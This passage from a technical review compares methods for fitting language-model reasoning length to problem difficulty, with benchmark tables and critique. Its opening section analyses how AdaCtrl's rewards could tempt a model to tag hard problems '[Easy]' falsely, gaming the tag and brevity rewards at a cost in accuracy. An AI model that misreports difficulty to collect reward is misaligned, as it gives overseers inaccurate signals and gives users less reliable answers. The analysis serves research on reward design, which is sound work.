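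If β is 1 and α stays at 0.5, the false tag increases the reward whenever the answer is less than half the length of the longest answer in the group.

The reward for correctness can outweigh the gain from a false tag. A right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, so if long reasoning raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, it adds 0.5 to the expected reward, enough to cancel the largest possible gain from the false tag. The incentive to mislabel is therefore strongest on problems where long reasoning hardly helps, including those the model can't solve at all. Calling such a problem easy would misstate its difficulty but save tokens with little loss of accuracy.

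Huang and colleagues tried α = 0.5 and β = 1 on the 7-billion-parameter model as one of several checks on the weights. Accuracy was 22.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 21.3% under equal weights, and changed by less than half a point on AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GSM8K. Responses to the two AIME sets still averaged over 15,000 tokens. They would have been far shorter if the model had started labeling most competition problems easy, so it apparently did not exploit the false tag on those problems.

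The rewards can also favour short answers when they are less accurate. If a group's result is "easy", the [Easy] tag earns between 0.5 and 1 point in tag and brevity rewards, and the [Hard] tag earns none. In an invented example, a model solves a problem 95% of the time with long reasoning and 60% of the time with short reasoning. While most attempts use long reasoning, most succeed and the group's result is "easy". A long [Hard] attempt then earns 0.90 on average, and an [Easy] attempt a tenth as long as the longest earns 1.19, even though it fails more often. Training would push the model towards short answers until its pass rate fell to about 62.5%, where the group's result starts to change to "hard".

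The pass rate measures how often a model solves a problem, but not whether it needs a long trace to do so. The reported results don't show that this lowers accuracy, though an average over a test set could hide losses on some problems.

The threshold seems to affect response length more than accuracy. When Huang and colleagues lowered it from 0.625 to 0.375, so that more problems counted as easy, the model's MATH-500 responses shrank from 3,196 tokens to 2,182, while accuracy went from 74.0% to 74.6%. On AIME 2024, responses shrank from 16,890 tokens to 13,385, and accuracy went from 21.3% to 20.0%.

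### What the rewards added

Huang and colleagues call it adaptive mode when the model chooses its own tag. (Users can also insert a forced tag.) They compared this mode with other ways of training the same models. One used DeepSeek-R1's long solutions for both easy and hard problems, followed by reinforcement learning for correctness alone. Another used the 8,000 tagged examples, again followed by reinforcement learning for correctness alone. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in the whole response in brackets:

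| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 11.3% (1,806) | 7.1% (1,174) | 73.0% (629) | 91.6% (273) |
| 7B, long examples, then correctness | 21.3% (18,779) | 17.5% (17,924) | 66.8% (8,422) | 88.9% (3,897) |
| 7B, tagged examples only | 11.3% (5,553) | 7.9% (6,237) | 71.0% (806) | 90.2% (345) |
| 7B, tagged examples, then correctness | 18.3% (16,912) | 14.6% (15,942) | 73.0% (3,798) | 90.7% (370) |
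| 7B, AdaCtrl | 21.3% (16,890) | 19.2% (15,749) | 74.0% (3,196) | 91.0% (349) |
| 14B, original | 11.7% (1,043) | 10.4% (1,136) | 73.6% (568) | 93.9% (215) |
| 14B, long examples, then correctness | 24.2% (18,549) | 23.3% (18,294) | 70.6% (6,398) | 91.1% (2,815) |
| 14B, tagged examples only | 12.9% (4,735) | 12.5% (6,431) | 76.2% (929) | 93.6% (288) |
| 14B, tagged examples, then correctness | 27.5% (17,722) | 24.2% (17,088) | 75.6% (4,657) | 94.0% (378) |
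| 14B, AdaCtrl | 34.6% (15,173) | 25.8% (14,477) | 79.2% (3,210) | 94.1% (316) |

The paper's most striking figure, a 91% cut in tokens on GSM8K, compares AdaCtrl with the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on long examples, which had learned to write thousands of tokens on grade-school arithmetic. The original Qwen model used only 273 tokens and was slightly more accurate than AdaCtrl, so on GSM8K AdaCtrl mostly avoids the extra length that training on long examples produces. AdaCtrl's advantage over the original model is on the AIME, where it writes at least nine times as much and solves two to three times as many problems.

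The fairest test of the tag and brevity rewards compares the model trained with them to one trained on the same tagged examples but rewarded only for correctness. At 7 billion parameters, the extra rewards cut tokens by 6% on GSM8K, 16% on MATH-500 and about 1% or less on the two AIME sets. At 14 billion, the cuts were between 14% and 31%. Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, most on AIME 2024 with the larger model, from 27.5% to 34.6%. Each AIME score comes from eight attempts at 30 problems, so the larger model got 17 more attempts right out of 240, and the smaller model got only seven more on the same set.

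Training without the extra rewards also widened the gap in response length between easy and hard problems. Responses grew from 5,553 tokens to 16,912 on AIME 2024 but only from 345 to 370 on GSM8K. Rewarding correct answers was evidently enough to train the model to reason longer on competition problems. This fits the calculation above, in which the tag reward for a short answer falsely tagged [Easy] is almost as large as for one correctly tagged [Hard], so the incentive to choose the second has to come mainly from the reward for correctness.

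A simpler method scored higher than AdaCtrl on two benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on S1.1, a small public set of long solutions, scored 29.6% on AIME 2025 against AdaCtrl's 25.8%, and 95.2% on GSM8K against 94.1%, though it used 16,168 tokens on AIME 2025 and 1,460 on GSM8K.

Huang and colleagues removed each of the extra rewards in turn from the 7-billion-parameter model's training. The last row, from the main comparison, has neither:

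| Rewards | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 21.3% | 19.2% | 74.0% | 91.0% |
| No tag reward | 17.1% | 16.3% | 72.2% | 89.9% |
| No brevity reward | 15.4% | 16.7% | 68.6% | 90.6% |
| Correctness only | 18.3% | 14.6% | 73.0% | 90.7% |

They conclude that both rewards are essential, since accuracy falls when either is missing. But on three of the four sets, the model with neither reward did better than the models with just one. Perhaps each reward does harm without the other, but it seems at least as likely that training runs differ by a few points by chance. It is also unclear why removing a reward for brevity should lower accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.4 points. The ablation results include only accuracy, so they don't show how the tags or the lengths changed.

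AdaCtrl also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model at mathematics. Training raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 85.1% to 87.5% and cut response length from 1,319 tokens to 882, so here the method did save tokens on easy problems compared with the untrained model. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 46.8% to 55.6%, but response length also rose, from 4,203 tokens to 6,398.

### Whether the tags are right

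Reinforcement learning raised the share of AIME 2024 responses that the 7-billion-parameter model tagged [Hard] from 18% to 99%. The share rose from 25% to 98% on AIME 2025 and from 1% to 24% on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the model continued to write [Easy] more than 99% of the time.

To check the tags, Huang and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 16 times and called a problem easy if more than 10 attempts succeeded. By this standard, the smaller model's tags were right 93.3% of the time on AIME 2024, 94.6% on AIME 2025, 87.8% on MATH-500 and 96.6% on GSM8K. The larger model's figures were similar.

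Three of these scores are less impressive than they look, because almost every problem in the set gets the same tag. Tagging every problem [Hard] would have scored between 92% and 95% on AIME 2024, given how rarely the model wrote [Easy] there. Tagging every problem [Easy] would have scored about 96% or 97% on GSM8K. These results show that the model can distinguish competition problems from school exercises, but they don't show that it can distinguish easier competition problems from harder ones.

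MATH-500 is a better test because it mixes easy and hard problems. By the same reasoning, always saying [Easy] would score somewhere between 64% and 88% on it. The score is probably well below the 88% that the model's tags achieved, since the model solves about 74% of the problems. Responses also grew longer with the human difficulty levels, from 363 tokens at level 1 to 6,257 at level 5. This is reasonable evidence that the tags separate easier problems from harder ones within a single set, at least when the set covers a wide range of difficulty.

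### A sentence instead of a tag

With TH2T ("Think-How-to-Think"), Liu and colleagues instead train models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which already write long traces and need to learn when to be brief. After finding that an opening sentence matched to the problem's difficulty shortened these models' responses, they fine-tuned the models to write the sentence themselves.

The first stage treats problems from the GSM8K training set as easy and problems from levels 3 to 5 of the MATH training set as hard. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size generates short solutions to the easy problems, and the reasoning model generates long solutions to the hard ones. As in AdaCtrl, the researchers discard wrong answers. They then begin each short solution with the sentence that describes the question as simple and mentions thinking quickly, and each long solution with the one that describes it as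 difficult and mentions thinking thoroughly. This stage uses 6,400 examples, half easy and half hard.

The second stage targets unnecessary reasoning in long traces. In some of the hard examples, the researchers use GPT-4 to find a check or detour that adds nothing, replace it with "Everything seems ok, let's move on," and cut off the rest. In others, they repeat a passage several times to imitate a loop, then add "Oh, I'm stuck in a loop. Time to break out." The full training set has 8,000 examples. The training doesn't use reinforcement learning, so it never compares the opening sentence with the model's own success rate.

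The table gives accuracy and average output tokens before and after training:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 91.5% (1,057) | 85.2% (2,857) | 50.0% (10,570) | 32.8% (5,349) |
| 7B, after | 92.9% (275) | 86.8% (1,772) | 50.0% (7,490) | 32.8% (4,166) |
| 14B, before | 93.6% (584) | 86.6% (2,306) | 50.0% (9,900) | 50.0% (3,847) |
| 14B, after | 94.1% (246) | 86.4% (1,343) | 50.0% (7,140) | 51.0% (1,901) |
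| 32B, before | 95.6% (717) | 87.2% (2,357) | 60.0% (9,605) | 52.0% (4,384) |
| 32B, after | 97.0% (263) | 88.0% (1,733) | 56.7% (7,004) | 52.0% (2,367) |

Training reduced tokens by 58% to 74% on GSM8K and by 27% to 29% on the AIME, and accuracy hardly changed. The 32-billion-parameter model's drop in accuracy on the AIME amounts to one problem. These savings are relative to models that people use, unlike AdaCtrl's largest savings. Some of the saving on harder problems comes from fewer responses getting stuck in repetition. Before training, 59.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on MATH ended in repetition that continued to the token limit, compared with 21.4% after training.

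The difficulty sentence itself accounts for a smaller part of the saving. When Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model without it, responses averaged 503 tokens on GSM8K, keeping about 70% of the full saving, and 1,906 tokens on MATH-500, keeping nearly 90%. The model had evidently learned much of the habit of answering easy questions briefly without stating that they were easy. The sentence helped most on GSM8K, the easiest set, as intended, and accuracy there was also 2 points lower without it.

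### Ratings before and after training

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the training changed how the 7-billion-parameter model rates difficulty. They asked it to score questions from 1 to 10 without solving them, and filled in the start of each reply so that the score had to come next. They then checked the scores against fixed labels, which counted all of GSM8K as easy, for example, and all of the AIME as hard.

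| Problems | Expected rating | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy | 14.9% | 98.3% |
| Omni-MATH, levels 1–2 | Easy | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, levels 4–5 | Hard | 13.3% | 93.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Hard | 16.7% | 96.7% |

The original model's "before" scores are lower than guessing would produce because it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which counts as wrong for every problem in the table. With only two options, it still did not separate the easy problems from the hard ones.

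The GSM8K result after training is weak evidence that the model can judge difficulty, because it had seen thousands of problems of that kind with a sentence calling them simple. Omni-MATH is a stronger test because none of its problems were in the training data. The model rated both the easier and the harder ones correctly, and it gave its ratings as numbers even though it had learned to express difficulty only in a sentence. The training apparently taught it something more general than how to recognise one collection of problems, but the test included only 30 Omni-MATH problems at each end of the difficulty scale.

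Liu and colleagues also report that the model became more confident in the first token of its output, which they take as an internal sign that it perceives difficulty. But a model that has learned to begin every response in one of two fixed ways would be more confident in its first token whether or not it had learned anything about difficulty.

The expected ratings are also the same for every model. A GSM8K problem counts as easy even for a model that always fails it, so the test measures agreement with the data set's reputation for difficulty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using each model's success rate over repeated attempts instead, as AdaCtrl's tag reward does.

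### A rating for each part of the response

Both methods give a problem a single label, although it may be hard in one respect and easy in another. *SWEAR* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to divide its answers to questions about recordings into sections. The model writes a rating from 1 to 5 before each of three of these sections, which cover planning, audio description, and reasoning. A simple question about a noisy recording could get a low rating for planning and a high one for description.

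The target ratings come from other programs, which score the recording's quality and complexity and the demands of the question. During reinforcement learning, the model does best if the length of each section, compared with a reference solution, is

target ratio = (rating + 27) ÷ 30

The ratio is 0.93 for a rating of 1 and 1.07 for a rating of 5, so the highest rating calls for only about 15% more text than the lowest. Most of the adjustment comes from the reference solutions, which a larger model had already shortened according to difficulty.

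This reward encourages the model to choose whichever rating suits the length it would have written anyway. The training therefore includes another term that pulls the model's ratings towards the outside scores. When Li and colleagues removed this term, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 70.3% on one set of 1,000 audio questions and from 62.0% to 59.4% on another. The responses became only slightly shorter, so shorter reasoning probably doesn't explain the drop.

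The full method was more accurate than the same model fine-tuned on long solutions without ratings, and used about 60% fewer tokens. However, a competing model, Omni-R1, scored 73.2% and 61.4% on the two sets with about seven tokens per answer, while SWEAR used nearly 200. Written reasoning of any length seems to add very little on these questions.

### A judgement or a style of answer

Liu and colleagues describe AdaCtrl as "more of a label-driven distillation". They object that the model mainly learns to imitate two kinds of solution and to switch between them with a tag. If so, the [Hard] tag indicates a style of solution more than a judgement about the problem.

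The first-stage results support this view. Training on tagged examples alone brought the 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K responses to 345 tokens, within four tokens of the final figure, when its tags were still badly wrong on the AIME. The tags' earlier name, "length-trigger tags", also fits. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it in the first version of the paper, where they presented the tags as a way for users to control response length, though they also said that the tag indicates how complex the reasoning needs to be.

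The second stage is harder to explain as imitation. The model had no examples of AIME problems tagged [Hard], and its use of that tag on them rose from 18% to 99% through rewards for its own attempts. Its tags on MATH-500 also agree with its own pass rates more often than a constant tag probably would. Even if the tag began as the name of a style, choosing the right style requires some judgement of the problem.

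The objection applies at least as well to TH2T, which uses only fine-tuning. Its short solutions come from another model, and its labels depend on which data set a problem came from. The two papers' scores also don't show which method is better. Liu and colleagues list scores on MATH-500 of 74.0% for AdaCtrl and 86.8% for TH2T, but they took AdaCtrl's score from its original paper, and the two methods started from different models. Before training, AdaCtrl's model scored 73.0% and TH2T's model scored 85.2%.

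A stronger test would compare the tags that a weak and a strong model give the same problems. If the tags reflect each model's estimate of its own ability, the two models should tag problems differently when only the stronger one can solve them. Huang and colleagues trained models of two sizes and could have checked this, but they report tag frequencies only for the smaller one. Training another copy under the same rewards with meaningless tags, such as [A] and [B], would also show whether the words "easy" and "hard" contribute anything.

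## Setting reasoning length from difficulty without a written label

Liu and colleagues' model kept most of its token savings without the difficulty sentence, and other methods use no label at all. Some set a token budget for each problem during training, which nobody sees afterwards. Others let the model choose between answering at once and reasoning first, or use a program to re-estimate the difficulty while the model is reasoning.

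### A budget that exists only in training

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAST*, drew 20 responses from a model to each problem in the MATH training set, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. They then gave each problem a budget:

budget = pass rate × average length of correct responses + (1 − pass rate) × maximum length

Suppose the model solves an easy problem 19 times out of 20, in 800 tokens on average. The budget is 0.95 × 800 + 0.05 × 4,096, or about 965 tokens. If it solves a hard problem four times out of 20, in 3,000 tokens on average, the budget is 0.2 × 3,000 + 0.8 × 4,096, or about 3,877. A problem it never solves gets the full 4,096. The formula assumes that the model needs more tokens on problems it often fails, which isn't true of every problem.

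Each response then gets a score that depends on how far its length is from the budget:

excess = (length − budget) ÷ budget

score if correct = 0.5 − 0.5 × excess, but never below 0.1

score if wrong = 0.9 × excess − 0.1, but never above −0.1

For the two invented problems, this gives:

| Response | Easy problem, budget 965 | Hard problem, budget 3,877 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0.69 | 0.92 |
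| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Wrong, 600 tokens | −0.44 | −0.86 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.10 | −0.54 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Shen and colleagues use these scores to choose pairs of responses for training, rather than training the model on the scores directly. For each problem, they pick up to two pairs, one of correct responses and one of wrong responses, each with the largest possible gap in score. They discard the 15% to 18% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They then train the model with a method called SimPO, which makes the better-scoring response in each pair more probable, per token, than the other. The better-scoring response is the shorter one when both are correct and the longer one when both are wrong.

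The budget therefore has less influence than the formula suggests. Among correct responses, the shortest always scores highest, even on a hard problem, so pairs of correct responses never train the model to write more. SimPO ignores the size of the score gap within a training pair, so the budget mainly affects which pairs are kept. Two correct responses that differ by 1,000 tokens can differ in score by up to 0.52 points on the easy problem but only 0.13 on the hard one, so pairs that favour the shorter response are more likely to be dropped when the problem is hard. Only pairs of wrong responses train the model to reason for longer, and they exist only for problems with at least two failures.

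Wrong pairs made up only 9% of the training set for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but they had a large effect. When the model was trained without them, its MATH-500 responses shrank from 4,039 tokens to 1,625 and its accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.0%. When it was trained on wrong pairs alone, its responses grew to 4,759 tokens and its accuracy rose to 94.6%. Some of the long wrong responses were probably unfinished, since the 4,096-token limit is close to this model's average length. If so, the model was partly learning not to stop before the limit.

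The table gives accuracy and average response length for two distilled models, before and after training on both kinds of pair:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 93.2% (4,039) | 60.0% (10,603) | 48.0% (8,021) |
| 7B, after | 93.6% (3,309) | 70.0% (10,804) | 51.5% (7,684) |
| 32B, before | 94.4% (3,782) | 73.3% (10,955) | 65.2% (6,410) |
| 32B, after | 95.8% (2,044) | 76.7% (7,023) | 65.2% (5,535) |

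As intended, the 7-billion-parameter model used fewer tokens on MATH-500 but not on the AIME. The larger model used fewer on both, though its reduction on MATH-500 was greater for level 1 problems (about 58%) than for level 5 problems (about 41%). Each model answered each question only once, so the smaller model's ten-point gain on the AIME amounts to three more problems solved. The researchers also chose the cutoff for discarding pairs by testing on 100 of the MATH-500 problems, which may slightly inflate the results on that set.

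For comparison, the 32-billion-parameter model was also trained without the push towards longer reasoning, to prefer its shortest correct response over its longest. This cut its MATH-500 responses to 1,107 tokens, but its AIME accuracy fell from 73.3% to 36.7%.

### Choosing whether to reason at all

A model can skip reasoning with a single token by closing the reasoning trace immediately after the marker that opens it, which leaves the trace empty, and then going on to its answer. Commercial routers use a separate program to choose whether to skip reasoning.

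*When2Think*, from September 2026, trains a model to make this choice and also to control the length of any reasoning it does. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, worked mainly with the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and about 40,000 competition problems. Before training, a reference copy attempts each problem 16 times, which gives a pass rate and an average length. During reinforcement learning, each attempt earns

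reward = correctness × (1 + 0.05 × bonus) − 0.9 × reference pass rate

The bonus is 1 for a direct answer. For an attempt with reasoning it is

bonus = e^(−0.9 × reference pass rate × length ÷ reference average length)

On a problem that the reference copy always solves, a correct answer with reasoning of average length gets a reward of 1.020 before the subtraction, and a correct direct answer gets 1.050. On a problem that the copy solves twice in 16 attempts, the rewards are 1.045 and 1.050. Answering directly therefore raises the average reward if it loses less than about 3% of the correct answers on the easy problem, or less than about 0.5% on the hard one. A wrong answer gets no bonus, however short it is, so this reward leaves less room than AdaCtrl's for giving up accuracy for brevity.

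The distilled model almost always reasons, so it would rarely produce direct answers in training and learn that they can work. Shim and colleagues force half of the training attempts to start with an empty trace and correct for this in the update. They also scale rewards across different problems, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. A rare success on a hard problem then keeps a high score even if it took a long trace.

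The next table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500. DeepScaleR-Preview is a model of the same size that trained on the same problems without this method:

| MATH-500 level | Original model | When2Think | DeepScaleR-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% (1,199) | 95.8% (619) | 94.0% (1,250) |
| 2 | 91.8% (1,724) | 92.9% (862) | 95.8% (1,533) |
| 3 | 85.7% (2,530) | 90.5% (1,447) | 93.9% (2,135) |
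| 4 | 79.4% (4,006) | 84.5% (2,277) | 87.7% (2,913) |
| 5 | 71.0% (6,830) | 70.7% (4,554) | 75.8% (4,703) |

Compared with the original model, When2Think saves about half the tokens at the two easiest levels and a third at the hardest, and is usually more accurate. Compared with DeepScaleR-Preview, it uses about half as many tokens on easy problems, but it is 3 to 5 points less accurate from level 2 upwards and saves almost no tokens at level 5. On AIME 2024, When2Think solved 56.0% of problems at least once in three attempts, up from 46.0% for the original model, and the average response fell from 14,195 tokens to 10,236. DeepScaleR-Preview reached 58.0% with an average of 8,473 tokens. The gains on hard problems may therefore come largely from further reinforcement learning, which seems to help this kind of small model anyway.

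At least in mathematics, the model reasons about a larger share of problems as difficulty increases. The share rises from about 20% at level 1 of MATH-500 to over 70% at level 5, and it is 85% on OlympiadBench and 100% on both years of the AIME. The model also seems to pick suitable questions to answer directly. On OlympiadBench, it solved 90.5% of the questions it answered directly at least once in three attempts, compared with 57.5% of those it reasoned about. The direct answers there still averaged 1,086 tokens, so they contain worked steps and lack only the separate reasoning trace.

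Outside mathematics, the model reasoned on nearly every question, including 97% of the easy ones and 99% of the hard ones in a selection of MMLU-Pro questions from 12 other subjects. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, it reasoned on 60% of the problems, and its average response grew from 590 tokens to 1,052. The extra tokens helped, since success within three attempts rose from 79.4% to 85.7%, but one would expect the model to use fewer tokens on grade-school arithmetic.

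A 7-billion-parameter version cut tokens at every level of MATH-500 but wrote 8% to 11% more on the AIME, where its accuracy also rose.

### Answering first and continuing if necessary

A model that skips its reasoning trace may still start to reason in the middle of its answer. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, noticed this when they began the model's replies with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model reasoned anyway, with phrases such as "wait" or "let us think step by step", on 42.6% of attempts at AIME 2024, compared with only 9.4% on MATH-500.

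This habit was useful. Given 256 attempts at each AIME problem, the model with the opening sentence solved 73% of the problems at least once, compared with 47% when the attempts in which it continued were excluded. But in single attempts it often failed to continue when it should have, and accuracy fell sharply.

The researchers therefore trained models with the sentence always in place. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty that applies only when the model's accuracy on a group of attempts reaches a threshold, which is 100% in the main experiments. For example, if every attempt in a group is correct and the shortest takes 300 tokens, an attempt of 1,324 tokens scores 0.75 and one of 2,348 or more scores 0.5. If any attempt in the group is wrong, no length penalty applies. The method teaches brevity with all-correct groups, which provide no training signal in ordinary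 GRPO, and correctness with groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

They compared this training with GRPO on two distilled models:

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 30.8% (16,794) | 84.9% (5,592) | 84.2% (2,303) |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 42.5% (9,005) | 89.7% (3,091) | 87.2% (1,764) |
| 1.5B, GRPO, sentence added afterwards | 24.7% (4,141) | 78.7% (1,185) | 80.2% (350) |
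| 1.5B, answer-first training | 43.3% (7,148) | 87.4% (1,613) | 85.4% (383) |
| 7B, original | 52.3% (13,188) | 92.3% (4,010) | 91.2% (1,432) |
| 7B, GRPO | 56.0% (12,328) | 94.6% (4,071) | 91.6% (1,732) |
| 7B, GRPO, sentence added afterwards | 27.7% (3,546) | 82.8% (729) | 86.7% (260) |
| 7B, answer-first training | 58.1% (11,281) | 94.1% (1,958) | 91.0% (243) |

After training, the models continued reasoning on about 81% of AIME attempts. On GSM8K, the smaller model did so 2.6% of the time and the larger, 7-billion-parameter model 0.3%. The larger model used 86% fewer tokens on GSM8K than its GRPO counterpart and was 0.6 points less accurate. Across five test sets, it averaged 76.7% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for GRPO, and used a quarter fewer tokens. The smaller model lost 1.2 points on average and used about a third fewer tokens.

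The threshold matters less than it might seem. When it is set to zero, the penalty always applies but still grows with the group's accuracy. With this setting, the smaller model scored 39.7% on the AIME using 5,894 tokens and 85.1% on MATH-500 using 1,463.

### Reading the difficulty of each step

All of these methods need a trained model. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) leaves the model unchanged and changes how a program picks the model's next words. Brown and colleagues' *Predictive Scheduling* reads a model's activations once, before the reasoning begins. *DyCon* reads them after every step, counting each blank line in the trace as the end of a step.

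They first run the model on 600 MATH problems. At the end of each step, they record the activations in one layer and the number of tokens left in the trace. They take the logarithm of that number, scale it from 0 to 1, and fit a linear formula that predicts it from the activations. This prediction is the estimated difficulty. A value near 1 means a lot of reasoning probably lies ahead.

When someone uses the model, the program updates the estimate after each step and makes words such as "wait" less likely. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For each reflection word whose logit is above the average, the program subtracts

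(1 − difficulty) × margin, if the difficulty is below a threshold

(1 − difficulty) × √margin, if it is at or above the threshold

where the margin is the distance above the average. Suppose "wait" is 16 points above it. At a difficulty of 0.3, below the threshold, the program subtracts 11.2, which cuts the odds of "wait" by a factor of about 73,000. At a difficulty of 0.8, above the threshold, it subtracts 0.8, which roughly halves them. The formula only ever subtracts, so DyCon can leave a hard step almost alone but can't make the model reflect more than it would have.

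The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and in tokens:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | +0.5 (−28%) | 0.0 (−19%) | +3.3 (−16%) | +8.6 (−29%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −0.2 (−27%) | 0.0 (−10%) | +3.3 (−12%) | +2.0 (−33%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0 (−31%) | 0.0 (−27%) | 0.0 (−17%) | +0.1 (−19%) |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0 (−34%) | −0.2 (−22%) | 0.0 (−4%) | 0.0 (−26%) |

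Within mathematics, the cuts in reasoning length were largest on the easiest set and usually smallest on the hardest. Accuracy barely changed, except that the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA rose from 38.4% to 47.0%.

Tu and colleagues also replaced the changing estimate with a fixed coefficient. With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% on AIME and 88.4% on MATH-500, compared with 53.3% and 92.0% for DyCon. But the fixed version also suppressed more reasoning overall, using 7,738 tokens on AIME compared with DyCon's 10,906, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from the amount of suppression rather than its failure to adapt.

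I think the bigger question is what the estimate measures.

 

The formula predicts how much more the model will write, which may be more than it needs to. Its predictions account for 64% of the variation in remaining length in the 7-billion-parameter model and 80% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. But if a model habitually writes thousands of tokens after finding the answer, even a perfect predictor would classify those steps as difficult and leave the reflection words in place.

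The predictor is also less accurate outside mathematics. On MultiChallenge, a set of long conversations, it gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking an average difficulty of 0.64, while the true figure, again based on remaining length, was 0.48. On GPQA it gave 0.61, and the true figure was 0.67. The overestimate on MultiChallenge makes DyCon keep reflection it would otherwise remove. The underestimate on GPQA makes it remove more than it should, though accuracy there did not suffer. Fitting the formula to a mixture of subjects brought the estimates closer to the true figures.

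### Stopping when the answer looks certain

Caldarella and colleagues needed an answer key to judge their forced answers. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also force answers partway through a trace, but judge them by the model's own probabilities:

1. Let the model reason for 1,000 tokens.
2. Add the words "Final Answer:" and the start of an answer box, and let the model fill it in with its most probable tokens.
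3. Take the lowest probability among the answer's tokens as the certainty.
4. If the certainty reaches the threshold, stop and give that answer. Otherwise discard it and continue for another 1,000 tokens.

The process also ends if the model finishes its trace or reaches 32,000 tokens. Taking the lowest probability is cautious, since one wrong digit makes a numerical answer wrong. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.93, the certainty is 0.93, which is below a threshold of 0.99, so the model keeps reasoning. Each check adds at most four answer tokens, so checking takes little compute.

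The researchers tested the rule on AIME 2025, with 64 runs per model. They saved complete traces and worked out afterwards where each threshold would have stopped them, so every threshold faced the same reasoning. For the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the results were:

| Certainty threshold | Average correct out of 30 | Tokens saved per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.31 | – |
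| 0.99 | 13.98 | 1,063 |
| 0.98 | 13.77 | 1,426 |
| 0.97 | 13.58 | 1,605 |
| 0.96 | 13.41 | 1,760 |

The strictest threshold saved over two million tokens in total, or 1,063 per question, which is a small saving on problems where this model was still finding new correct answers at 10,000 tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 22.17 correct answers to 21.89 at all four thresholds because its certainty was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

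Nogueira and colleagues also let the models leave a problem blank if the certainty stayed below 0.99. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one. Phi-4's score rose from 14.34 to 17.33, which implies that it gave about 0.8 fewer correct answers and 3.8 fewer wrong ones. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose only from −1.38 to −0.78, which implies that it still answered nearly 29 of the 30 problems and got about half of them wrong.

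Certainty tends to rise as a trace gets longer, even after the number of correct answers has levelled off. A long trace can itself make a model certain of an answer, and high certainty is then weak evidence that the answer is right. The 14-billion-parameter model would have scored 6.91 if it had left blank every question on which it wasn't certain by 11,000 tokens.

### Early and revised estimates

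The five methods differ in when they judge difficulty and in what anyone can do about a bad judgement:

| Method | When it makes the estimate | Whether it can correct an error midway | What a person can read or override | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAST | Before training, for each training problem | Only if the model changes course unprompted | Nothing separate from the response | About 10,000 preference pairs |
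| When2Think | At the start of the response, with length left open | Partly: a trace can stop early or run on | Whether the trace is empty, which an operator could force | Reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems |
| Answer-first | While answering | Yes, by starting to reason | Whether the answer turns into reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
| DyCon | After every step | Yes, but it can only suppress reflection | A number from 0 to 1, which an operator could replace | A linear formula fitted to 600 problems |
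| Certainty-guided stopping | Every 1,000 tokens | Yes, until it stops | A provisional answer, its certainty and the threshold | None |

An early estimate of difficulty can save tokens from the start. Certainty-guided stopping can't end a trace before its first check at 1,000 tokens, so it would save little on GSM8K, where the answer-first models finished in a few hundred. A later estimate can draw on the work so far, including signs of difficulty that weren't apparent from the question. But mistakes in that work also carry over into the estimate, as the 14-billion-parameter model's confident wrong answers show.

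AdaCtrl's tag is easier to use than any of these signals, because anyone can read and replace it. Only someone who runs the model or can see its token probabilities can get DyCon's number or the certainty score. Certainty-guided stopping also needs answers short enough to check in a few tokens, so it suits AIME problems but not essays or long programs.

The published scores don't show which approach works best, even where the starting model is the same. Shen and colleagues, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, and Tu and colleagues all started with the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but measured its accuracy on AIME 2024 before any changes as 60.0%, 52.3% and 50.0%, respectively. That spread is larger than most of the gains they report. Running DyCon twice on the same model, once as designed and once with each problem's first estimate held fixed, would directly test whether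 revising the estimate helps. DyCon's own comparison with a fixed coefficient doesn't test this, because the coefficient is the same for easy and hard problems from the first step.

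## Adaptive thinking in commercial models

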